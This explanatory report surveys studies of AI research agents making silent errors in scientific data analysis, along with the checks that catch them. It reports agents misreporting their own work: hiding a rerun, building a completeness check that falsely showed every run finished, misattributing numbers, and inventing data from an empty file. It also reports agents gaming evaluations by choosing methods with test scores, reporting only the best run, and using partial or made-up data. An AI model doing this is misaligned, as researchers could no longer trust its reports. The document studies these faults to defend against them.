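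One outcome was the time an eye took to reach a visual acuity of at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The reference analysis included 5,978 eyes, but when the agent worked from its own plan, seven of the nine runs included only 5,794. Wu and colleagues traced the difference to a strict inequality, such as "greater than" used in place of "greater than or equal to", which drops every case exactly on the boundary. All six runs in the chat window and the coding tool made the same error and got the same count.

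The main result did not reveal the problem, because the median time was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, with or without the missing eyes. In a separate session, the model produced the published count of 5,978, perhaps with the help of a web search, but it never compared that number with its own count.

A written plan fixed the boundary in nearly all the runs, but the agent did not follow all of it. The reference analysis used a Cox model, which estimates how strongly a factor affects the rate of an event. For each five letters of better vision at the start, the rate of reaching 70 letters was higher by a ratio of 1.434. The plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of this model and explained why. Every run that divided each eye's follow-up into intervals, as the plan described, included the number of injections anyway. The ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in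 four of the eight completed runs and stayed close to the reference in the other four. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce what a plan includes more reliably than its deliberate omissions.

One of these runs made an error that looked like an improvement. The agent switched from the R programming language to Python and split the follow-up into too many intervals, which produced 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949. The model's concordance, the share of comparable pairs of eyes that it puts in the right order, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. A concordance of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Researchers tend to investigate results that look bad, so they may miss an error that makes a result look unusually good.

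The same run reversed the effect of starting vision on how long good vision lasted. The agent called the association paradoxical in its summary and offered an explanation, but did not go back to the code.

Even a correct number could mislead. Five runs reported a ratio of 1.075 because they calculated it per letter instead of per five letters. The two ratios are equivalent (1.075<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.44), but a doctor comparing 1.075 with the published 1.434 might conclude that starting vision hardly mattered.

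The agent chose suitable statistical methods in all nine of its own plans, and the numbers in its result summaries matched the logs in nearly every run. Of the 17 longer narrative summaries, eight had no faults, seven had a minor one and two had serious ones. However, a good plan did not guarantee good code. The two most careful plans led to two of the worst analyses. In one of these, the code crashed and the agent reported results from a corrected rerun without saying it was a rerun.

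The agent also did not test its models unless asked. A Cox model assumes that the effect of each factor stays constant over time, and none of the original runs checked this. When Wu and colleagues explicitly requested diagnostic tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. In the same follow-up work, they also found that several variables in the reference analysis violated the assumption, and that the analysis had not accounted for some eyes belonging to the same patient. The agent's original analyses had the same omissions, so a run could match the reference perfectly and still be open to criticism.

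The study covers one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere. Human analysts make these kinds of errors too. A statistician can also write the wrong inequality, but is less likely to make the same mistake in six independent attempts.

### Astrophysics with and without documentation

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for research, on 18 astrophysics tasks. Fourteen were calculations with CAMB, a standard program that predicts the properties of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The researchers ran each task ten times, giving the system one attempt per run, without planning or review. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by multiplying a mark for the settings by a mark for the numerical output.

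| System | Runs with complete output | Average score | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 9% | About 0 | No valid output |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 | Reasonable settings, wrong numbers |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 96% | 0.85 | Correct |

The documentation made by far the largest difference to the score. Without an agent, the model failed in an obvious way about 91% of the time. With the agent but no documentation, far more runs produced a complete set of numbers, but about 47% of all runs were classed as wrong computation. The agent got the code to run, but many of the crashes had in effect become silent errors.

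These one-shot tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. A newer model would probably know CAMB better or look up what it did not know. But two tasks failed almost every time even with the documentation, because it did not cover the final processing of the output. In one, most runs left out a single setting and produced a curve that was wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

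The other four tasks were research problems, which CMBAgent ran five times each in a longer mode with planning, criticism and retries. One task was to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, the universe's present rate of expansion, from the brightness of exploding stars. All four completed runs got the dark-energy share right. But these data cannot determine the Hubble constant, because a faster expansion with fainter stars fits them equally well. The system had allowed values from 50 to 90, in the usual units, and its estimate reflected that range. The middle of the range is 70, close to published measurements, so a number that came from an assumption could look like a good measurement.

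The prompt had asked for both quantities, so the mistake was reporting the Hubble constant as a real measurement. A careful scientist would have said that the data could not provide it.

Another task was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. Across five runs, the largest estimate was about 800 times the smallest. Three runs gave unphysical values for how concentrated the dark matter is towards the centre. The system noted the odd shape of its uncertainties in one run, but it never warned that an answer was physically implausible. The extra planning and criticism did not prevent these unflagged errors, although five runs per task are too few to estimate how often they happen.

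### A wrong equation with a good fit

Scientists often judge an equation by how closely it fits the data, and an agent can judge its own equations the same way. *From Data to Theory* (Alfred and Sundararaghavan, 2026) shows how this can fail. The paper's agent, running on either GPT-4 or GPT-5, chose an equation, wrote code to fit it and assessed the result. Both versions succeeded with two textbook laws, one for the strength of metals and one for crack growth.

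The harder case was Kuhn's equation, which predicts an energy gap between electron levels in long organic molecules:

Δ*E* = (*h*²/8*mL*²)(*N* + 1) + *V*<sub>0</sub>(1 − 1/*N*)

Here *L* is the length of the molecule, *N* is the number of mobile electrons, *h* is Planck's constant and *m* is the mass of an electron. The fit adjusts only *V*<sub>0</sub>, the gap for an infinitely long molecule. The agent had to take the equation from a research paper. GPT-5 found all of it, but GPT-4 left out the factor (1 − 1/*N*).

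| | Complete equation | Equation with the missing factor |
|---|---|---|
| *R*², where 1 is a perfect fit | 0.9770 | 0.9764 |
| Typical error, in electronvolts | 0.0299 | 0.0303 |
| Fitted *V*<sub>0</sub>, in electronvolts | 1.619 | 1.600 |

The missing factor is close to 1 for long molecules, and the fit compensated for its absence by lowering *V*<sub>0</sub> by about 1%. This made the wrong equation's result slightly closer to the expected value of about 1.6. Nobody could tell from these numbers which equation was right.

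The difference would matter outside the range of the data. For a molecule with six mobile electrons, the missing factor is 5/6, and the two fitted equations differ by 0.25 electronvolts, about eight times the typical error. Checking a prediction for a short molecule would therefore have been a much better test than checking the fit again.

The two models also responded differently when a tool failed quietly. When GPT-5 tried to read the paper's PDF, the tool returned a single character. GPT-5 detected the failure and used a web version of the paper instead. GPT-4 treated an error message as valid text and continued. Newer models may be better at catching such failures, but the good fit of the incomplete equation would be just as convincing from any model.

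### The arithmetic of a chain

As with a sequence of tool calls, the success rates of the steps in an analysis chain multiply if the errors are independent. Suppose a chain has twelve steps, each of which is right 97% of the time. All twelve are right in

0.97<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.69,

or 69% of runs. Almost a third of the results depend on at least one wrong step, even though each step looks dependable by itself.

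Checks can improve this considerably. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the chance *p*′ that a step is right after a check:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

where *p* is the chance that the step was right before the check. The check catches a wrong step with probability *c*, and the agent then repairs it with probability *r*. The check wrongly flags a correct step with probability *f*, and the attempted repair spoils it with probability *b*. If the checks catch and repair 80% of wrong steps and never spoil a correct one, then *p*′ = 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.994, and 0.994<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.93. About 93% of runs then have no undetected error.

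| Effect of the checks | Chance that one step ends up right | Chance that all twelve do |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 97.0% | 69% |
| Repair 80% of wrong steps | 99.4% | 93% |
| Repair 80%, but spoil 1% of correct steps | 98.4% | 83% |
| Repair 15% of wrong steps | 97.5% | 73% |

The table shows that false alarms can do substantial harm. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, so spoiling just 1% of the correct steps undoes much of the benefit.

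The 80% is an assumption, and real checks may do much worse. Dastidar measured the checks in a commercial business analysis agent on spreadsheet tasks. The checks caught about 20% of the failures, and the agent repaired about 75% of those, or about 15% of all failures. The last row is based on this result, although Dastidar measured whole tasks rather than single steps. Dastidar works for the company that makes the agent, which if anything makes the low figure more credible.

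*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption of independence with simulated business tasks that agents had to complete through a series of requests to other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If failures were independent, it would pass 0.949<sup>20</sup> ≈ 35% of chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the test did not check every intermediate step in a chain.

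The rest probably comes from clustered errors. An agent that handles the early part of a job well tends to handle the later part well too, but it fails repeatedly on other jobs. In one group of 169 failures, agents did all the work correctly but delivered a wrong or incomplete final answer, and 167 of these failures came from two of the nine simulated settings. If an agent is reliable on one kind of data and unreliable on another, a formula based on its average underestimates its reliability on the first kind and overestimates it on the second.

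A check can also fail for the same reason as the step it checks. If an agent does not know that the protein sample was diluted, it may check its answer of 100 by repeating the calculation, and it will get 100 again. This check will almost never catch the missed dilution, however well it catches other errors.

### Why reruns agree on a wrong answer

Repeating an analysis may not reveal an error if every run makes it for the same reason. All six chat and coding runs made the Moorfields boundary error. If each run had an independent 10% chance of making it, the chance of all six doing so would be 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million, so the runs cannot have been independent in that sense. They shared a model, a dataset and a request that did not specify the boundary, and the model filled that gap in the same way each time.

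A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) had three chat models each select 20 borderline genes from a table of statistical results, ten times over. Each model gave the same list in all ten runs. Gemini 3's list matched the reference list exactly, but GPT-5.2's had an overlap score of only 0.14, which means the two lists of 20 shared about five genes. This was a small test on one dataset, and the models did not run any code, so it is weak evidence of how often agents make such errors.

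An agent's own tests can share its errors too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent that misreads a request will write both the program and the tests from the same misreading, so the program will pass. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the misreading from the first agent's code or notes. In Dastidar's study, a small model trained for checking rescued six spreadsheet tasks, compared with two when the model that had produced the spreadsheets also checked them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a separate checker is worth having.

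Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

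Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment which found that programmers working separately made many of the same mistakes. In the new experiment, coding agents using various models and programming languages wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers kept the 48 programs that passed all 200 acceptance tests and ran them on a million further cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

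Voting still reduced failures on average, from about 387 of the million cases for a single program to about 131 for a group of three. About two thirds of the possible groups had no failures, but the others averaged about 416, more than the average single program, because at least two of their three members shared the same errors and outvoted the third.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one answer needs checking. The mass estimates for NGC 3198 varied so much that a second run would probably have revealed a problem. Repeating the analysis in the chat window and the coding tool did not reveal the boundary error in the Moorfields data, because every run gave 5,794. The discrepancy appeared only in Cowork, where two of the three runs counted 5,978.

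## Do the numbers and figures in the report match what was computed?

An agent can run an analysis correctly and still misreport it, because writing the report is a separate step. The model picks numbers from its files, puts them into sentences and tables, and draws the figures. Four kinds of fault can occur here, and they need different checks.

| Fault | Example with a protein plate | What can expose it |
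|---|---|---|
| A number never produced | The agent gives a standard deviation for a sample that had only one well | A search of the files for any source |
| A misattributed number | It reports sample B's concentration as sample A's | A comparison of the number's label in the file with the sentence in the report |
| A favourable run selected | It fits the standard curve in five ways and reports only the tidiest fit | A log of all the runs |
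| A figure that misstates its data | It starts the axis of a bar chart at 900, so 1,000 looks twice as tall as 950 | Redrawing the figure and checking its axes |

A report free of all four can still be wrong, because it may faithfully repeat an error made before the write-up.

### Papers on 15 open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports the broadest test of this kind. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups that, as far as they knew, nobody had published to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each problem, nine agents each received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed task description, and had to write a new paper with no time limit. The tasks were purely computational, so the agents did not handle new instrument measurements.

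The language model GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 submissions against a checklist. The integrity items included whether the reported numbers could be traced to recorded outputs and whether the method in the paper matched the code. A submission had to pass every integrity item, and 114 of the 135 failed.

| Model | Submissions passing the integrity check, out of 15 | Integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|
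| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Many submissions had more than one of these problems. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into its code and presented as computed.

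Some false claims came from the agent's own checks. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch program listed them at only one. The agent then built its completeness check from that list instead of the original plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned runs had never started.

The all-or-nothing rule makes the results look worse than a count of individual items would. If a submission needed to pass only 90% of the integrity items, GPT-6 Astra would pass 13 times, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 would each pass nine times, and the other six agents would still never pass.

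The judge is a bigger concern, because GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers as well as the others. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with the scientists' and found agreement on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its research goal. That comparison did not directly test the integrity verdicts.

### Are the wrong numbers invented?

A failed integrity check does not reveal whether the agent made a number up or copied the wrong one. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went back to the same submissions to find out. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked by hand for the source of each in the agent's files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

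- 158 were traceable to the right result.
- 47 were in the files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.
- 6 had no source in the files.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed. The researchers estimated the share at 81% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. The other six don't prove fabrication either, because some were quoted from earlier papers and others were probably values the agent calculated while writing and never saved.

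The misattributed numbers included a standard deviation of 0.0453 from another run, which the agent reported as its method's error. A score of 0.9992 reported for a proposed method belonged to the baseline. In another paper, the agent reported that a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, but the matching entry in its files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

Two of the study's authors labelled the numbers. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after one of them had corrected four labels to follow the written rules. The share of misattributed numbers could well differ for other kinds of work, but the finding matters for how a laboratory checks a report. The obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for the reported value, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers because nearly all of them were somewhere in the files.

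The search isn't much better at catching invented numbers. When the team slightly altered real values, 88% of the altered ones still matched some entry. An agent's files may contain thousands of numbers, and many will agree to three or four digits by chance.

### A checker that reads the labels

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks whether a number's label in the files fits the sentence that reports that number. The program contains no language model, so it gives the same result every time.

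Suppose an agent reports a mean absorbance of 0.020 for the blank wells on a protein plate. The checker first collects every entry in the result files that rounds to 0.020. It skips the agent's code, notes and draft paper, because a number written there is not evidence that an analysis produced it. It also skips large blocks of raw data, which rarely contain a summary result.

Next, it compares two sets of words. *C* contains the meaningful words around the number in the report, and *E* contains those in the entry's label and file name. The score is

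*s* = (number of words in both sets) / (√(number of different words in total) × √(number of words in *C*))

If *C* is {mean, absorbance, blank, wells} and *E* is {plate1, blank, absorbance}, the sets share two words and contain five distinct words in total, so *s* = 2 / (√5 × √4) ≈ 0.45. The number needs a score of at least 0.12. An entry from a timer would share no words with the sentence and score zero.

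The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the agent did not report. For 0.020 these would be 0.010, 0.012 and so on up to 0.030, leaving out 0.020 itself. If *m* decoys score at least as high as the real number, the checker calculates

*p* = (1 + *m*) / 11

and certifies the number only if *p* is at most 0.1. Since 1/11 is about 0.09 and 2/11 is about 0.18, the real number has to beat all ten decoys.

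In one paper, the agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored the match at 0.38 and certified the reported number. Another agent reported 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. A human also labeled it as misattributed.

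The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. The word comparison provides most of the protection against misattribution. The decoys mainly protect against coincidence. With them, the checker certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9%.

The checker's main drawback is that it certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. It also skips whole numbers, such as a concentration of 1,000 micrograms per millilitre. A certified number may still be wrong. If an agent did not correct for the tenfold dilution and saved 100.0 as the sample's concentration, the checker could certify that value, since the report would match the file.

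### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

Among the labelled results, the checker did not certify 126 numbers. People traced 80 of these to the right source, and the other 46 were unsupported, so rejecting every uncertified number would have discarded more sound numbers than unsupported ones.

The team examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one. Another 13 fell just short of the required score, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. For the remaining six, the decoys scored as well as the real value because the files contained many similar results with similar labels. This last problem would probably be common in plate-reader data. If one blank well reads 0.020 and another reads 0.022 under the same label, the checker cannot certify either.

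A language model can help with the numbers the checker can't certify. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable results. However, it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed numbers, while the checker accepted seven. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, the model and the checker both accepted 52 numbers and were right about 51. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for a person to review.

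They also ran the checker on 99 complete submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, even though it had passed about 90% of the judge's integrity items. This gap may exist because the judge's items mainly covered headline results. Only two or three items per paper addressed the sources of numbers, while the papers contained an average of 147 numbers that the checker could assess. The researchers have not confirmed this explanation, but it is a good reason to check some of the less prominent numbers in a report too.

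The count of 114 failures also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions in a different harness, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges disagreed on eight submissions. Both ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third, so favouritism by the original judge is unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's lead. But nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert, and neither judge's pass rate is a precise measure of honesty.

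### Picking the best run

A number can have a clear source and still be misleading if the agent ran the analysis many times and reported only the best result. If ten runs of the same method differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best will on average be about 3 points above the true mean (1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1). The claim-to-evidence checker would not flag this number, because it did come from the run that the report describes.

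In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025, published in *PNAS* in 2026), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 make this kind of selection. Both systems run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Machine-learning researchers develop a method on training and validation data, and keep separate test data for a final measurement. If they use the test data to choose between methods, the final score is no longer a fair estimate of how well the chosen method works on new data.

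The researchers took five versions of an experiment that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones. A system that chose fairly would have made the same choices in both cases.

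| System | Chose the best version on training and validation data | Chose the worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82.0% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores to make their choice, partly because their design let the component that picked the winner see those scores. Hiding the scores until after the choice would stop that component from using them to choose.

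Another experiment showed that an agent can report a number it did compute, but on the wrong data. Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a method tested on the full data should score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In those three runs and two others, it had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

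These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer agents have shown similar behaviour. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents had to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement in that paper. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who summarise the full results, the agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew they were doing it. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

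An agent does much the same thing in a laboratory when it tries several background corrections, or several ways of excluding outliers, and keeps the one with the smallest *p*-value. Trying several methods is often sensible, but the report needs to include how many the agent tried and how it chose.

A reader cannot reliably detect selection from the finished report. Luo and colleagues had a language model check papers for four kinds of methodological fault, including selection. They already knew which papers contained the fault in question, and half of them did. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For selection, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%, but even with the logs and code the model missed a third of the cases and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound papers.

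The harness runs and logs every tool call, so ordinary code can count the runs and add a line such as "one of five fits tried" to the report, without a language model's judgement. The researcher can also set the rule for choosing between methods before the agent sees any results. Neither measure helps if the agent can run analyses outside the log.

### Can a model check a figure by looking at it?

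Current models are less reliable at reading images than one might expect from their scores on scientific questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on closely related versions of a question, their average fell to about 86%.

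Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text, so a model that misreads an image can't be relied on to correct itself by reasoning for longer.

The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. The team also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and the examples are everyday pictures, not scientific plots. But a model also has to count objects and match colours when it counts data points or matches a curve to its legend. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on tasks from reading text to visual tracking, also found consistent weaknesses on images that people find easy. Having a model look at a figure is still useful for catching obvious faults, such as a label that covers the data or an empty panel, but it is a poor way to confirm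 that each point is in the right place.

### Regenerating a figure

Checking the data behind the image is safer. The agent should save the table of plotted values, the script that drew the figure and the software versions it used. A separate program can then rerun the script on the saved table in a clean environment. If the script fails or draws something different, the figure in the report did not come from those files as the agent described.

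The comparison should use the plotted values as well as the image, because two copies of a figure may differ slightly in font alone and a single misplaced point can be hard to see. Most plotting libraries let a program read back the coordinates of every point and bar, the axis limits and the label text. For the protein standards in the first section, the line *A* = 0.020 + 0.0040*c* gives absorbances of 0.120, 0.220 and 0.420 at 25, 50 and 100 micrograms per millilitre. A check could confirm that the plotted line passes through those points and that the horizontal axis has the right unit.

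Regeneration alone cannot catch a mistake in the script. If the script plots the wrong column, it will do so again, and the two figures will match. The program also has to compare the plotted values with the result table. It should match them by sample name, because if only one table has been sorted, matching by row can attach every value to the wrong sample.

Error bars can be mislabeled in much the same way as the misattributed numbers above. With four repeat measurements, the standard error is half the standard deviation (1/√4 = 0.5). If the script draws standard errors and the caption calls them standard deviations, the measurements will look twice as consistent as they are. Storing both quantities under explicit names and building the caption from the one the script uses prevents this.

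Some misleading figures pass all of these checks. In the bar chart from the start of this section, the values 950 and 1,000 are correct and the axis is labelled accurately, but the second bar is twice as tall as the first because the axis starts at 900. A simple rule can flag bar charts whose axis does not start at zero, but a researcher has to decide whether an unusual scale or a narrow range of data gives a fair impression.

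The numbers in the text can come from the stored results in the same way. The software can have the model insert a reference to an entry, such as "plate 1, sample A, original concentration, mean", instead of typing "1,000". Ordinary code then replaces the reference with the value and its unit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think that generating reports from result files would remove most of the misattribution they found, although they did not test this. The model could still choose the entry for sample B, but a reviewer would see the wrong name next to the number without searching the files.

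## Which checks can stop a wrong step while the analysis runs?

A runtime check tests a step just before or just after it runs, so the agent can correct a mistake before later steps depend on it. Checks on the finished report come too late to do this. Most runtime checks are a few lines of ordinary code and need no language model.

### Simple checks on a table

| Check | Example with a protein plate | What it can miss |
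|---|---|---|
| Schema | The file has a "well" column and a numerical "absorbance" column | Readings at the wrong wavelength under the right name |
| Units | Every concentration has a unit, and the code converts before combining values | A wrong unit in the original file |
| Missing values | Every sample has a dilution factor | A calculation that never uses the factor |
| Allowed range | A blank well reads between 0.010 and 0.030 | A wrong value inside the range |
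| Explicit join key | The code matches readings to samples by well | Two samples swapped on the layout sheet |
| Row count | 96 readings and 96 layout rows give 96 joined rows | One well lost and another duplicated |
| No swallowed exceptions | The analysis stops if a file fails to load | Errors that raise no exception |

The range check could catch the double blank subtraction described earlier. If the plate reader's software had already corrected the whole file, the blank well would read about zero and fail the check.

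Row counts are most useful before and after a join, which combines two tables by matching rows on a shared value, the key. Suppose the plate file uses well names like A1 and A2, but the layout sheet uses A01 and A02. Only the wells in columns 10 to 12 have the same name in both, so an ordinary join keeps 24 of the 96 wells and drops the other 72 without an error. If the layout sheet instead lists one well twice, the join produces 97 rows and counts that sample twice. *GROUND* (2026), a system for querying business data, guards against similar double counting by requiring queries that count repair orders to count distinct order numbers, not rows.

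The row count has to come from code, because the model may misreport it. In a test from *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a sensor file contained nine column headings and no data. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and gave a bearing temperature of 62.3 °C. Every model in the test invented data in all three scenarios of this kind. A rule that stops the analysis when a table has no rows would have prevented this.

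An exception is the signal a program raises when an operation fails. Code can catch the exception and carry on, for example by filling in zeros for a plate it could not read. Programmers call this swallowing the exception, and it turns an obvious failure into a silent one. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people for 15 patterns that can hide failures. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, compared with 0.242 for the human files. Parris built the scanner, and the count covers more than swallowed exceptions, so this is only weak evidence that agents swallow them more often. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that error handling, which includes the code that catches exceptions, was the least tested part of agents' code changes, with tests missing up to 81% of it in Python.

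A language model can make an unreported error much harder to spot. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that saved a web server's error message as if it were data. A model then read the message and wrote a confident report about a crisis at the company Hugging Face.

A harness can reject code that catches an exception without raising it again or marking the result as failed. Some exceptions justify a fallback, such as retrying a dropped connection, but the laboratory should decide in advance which fallbacks to allow. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, report that one of their climate agents lost access to a simulation and substituted a different one. The agent logged the substitution, but it changed what the set of simulations represented.

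Data can pass all these checks and still go unused. Kuznetsov and colleagues also describe a test in which an agent calculated the water balance of river basins without weighting each grid cell by the fraction that is land, although its script had located the data on cell areas. The values were within a few per cent of the reference, so the figure looked fine. When the same models could use only validated tools, the share of tasks they solved on the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%. There were only seven tasks, but for a correction that is always needed, a validated routine is safer than a check that the input exists.

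### How RADAR checks an operation

*Fail Loudly* describes RADAR, a system that builds a record of the data as the agent works and checks each operation against it. RADAR starts by examining every file and writing a "Source Card" with the file's location, columns and typical values. The card also includes whether RADAR inspected the whole file or only part of it.

The agent then uses eight types of operation, including loading a table, listing a column's values, running a database query and submitting the answer. Each type has fixed arguments, and for a query the agent has to name the input tables. RADAR records the columns and number of rows in the result so that it can compare the next operation with them. The agent can also run ordinary Python, but most of the checks in the paper concern database queries, so Python code is probably checked less.

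Suppose the agent wants only the rows where the country is "United States". RADAR may reject this filter only if it has a complete list of the values in that column. If *d* is the number of different values in the column, ignoring blanks, the list is complete when

0 < *d* ≤ *τ*, and the list contains exactly *d* entries with no repeats,

where *τ* is the longest list RADAR will accept. In the paper's example the complete list is USA and Canada, so *d* = 2. "United States" is not on it, and RADAR rejects the filter and returns the two values, which lets the agent switch to "USA". If RADAR had seen only the first 20 rows, "United States" might appear in row 21, so it would let the query run.

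Returning the accepted values matters as much as rejecting the filter, because Li and colleagues found that models left to guess synonyms may never find the accepted term. When a RADAR query runs but returns nothing, the software adds a diagnosis of the filters and join keys. It leaves the next step to the agent, because an empty result may be correct.

In another example, the task was to show two Top-5 rankings side by side. A competing agent joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the database paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other. The result was a well-formed table with 25 rows instead of five. Here, RADAR rejected the query before it ran because both inputs had several rows and the query had no pairing condition. The agent then paired the entries by rank. An agent that needs every combination, such as each drug at each dose, can request this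 explicitly.

### What did RADAR's checks catch?

The researchers compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent whose failures they had audited, on 1,054 tasks from three test sets. One test set, KramaBench, has 104 tasks on large, mixed collections of files from six fields, including astronomy and biomedicine. Both systems used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a silent error | 405 | 289 |
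| Tasks with no result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, as a share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, as a share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, as a share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Transformation errors, such as bad joins, account for about 80 of the 116 silent errors that RADAR avoided. These errors often leave a conflict in the data, such as a table with too many rows or a filter value that doesn't exist.

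When an agent selects the wrong data for a question, the data usually show no sign of the mistake. If a researcher asks about this week's plate and the agent opens last week's, the file still has 96 wells, the right columns and plausible readings. If the researcher wants only the treated samples and the agent includes the controls, every filter value is still valid. A check on the data can't catch either mistake, because the error is in how the agent interpreted the request.

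RADAR and DS-STAR differ in many ways, so the researchers also switched off parts of RADAR. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 without the runtime checks and to 409 without the initial exploration of the files. Exploring the files first therefore helped at least as much as checking the operations. The counts cover only runs that scored zero, so they leave out results that were partly wrong.

Even with its checks, RADAR took less time and money than DS-STAR on KramaBench, at 89 seconds per task against 307 and $1.16 for the whole set against $3.47. It scored 0.723, compared with 0.484 for DS-STAR and 0.768 for human experts. However, it did slightly worse than DS-STAR on the easy questions in one of the other sets, scoring 80.6% against 86.1%.

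### Does the computation match the request?

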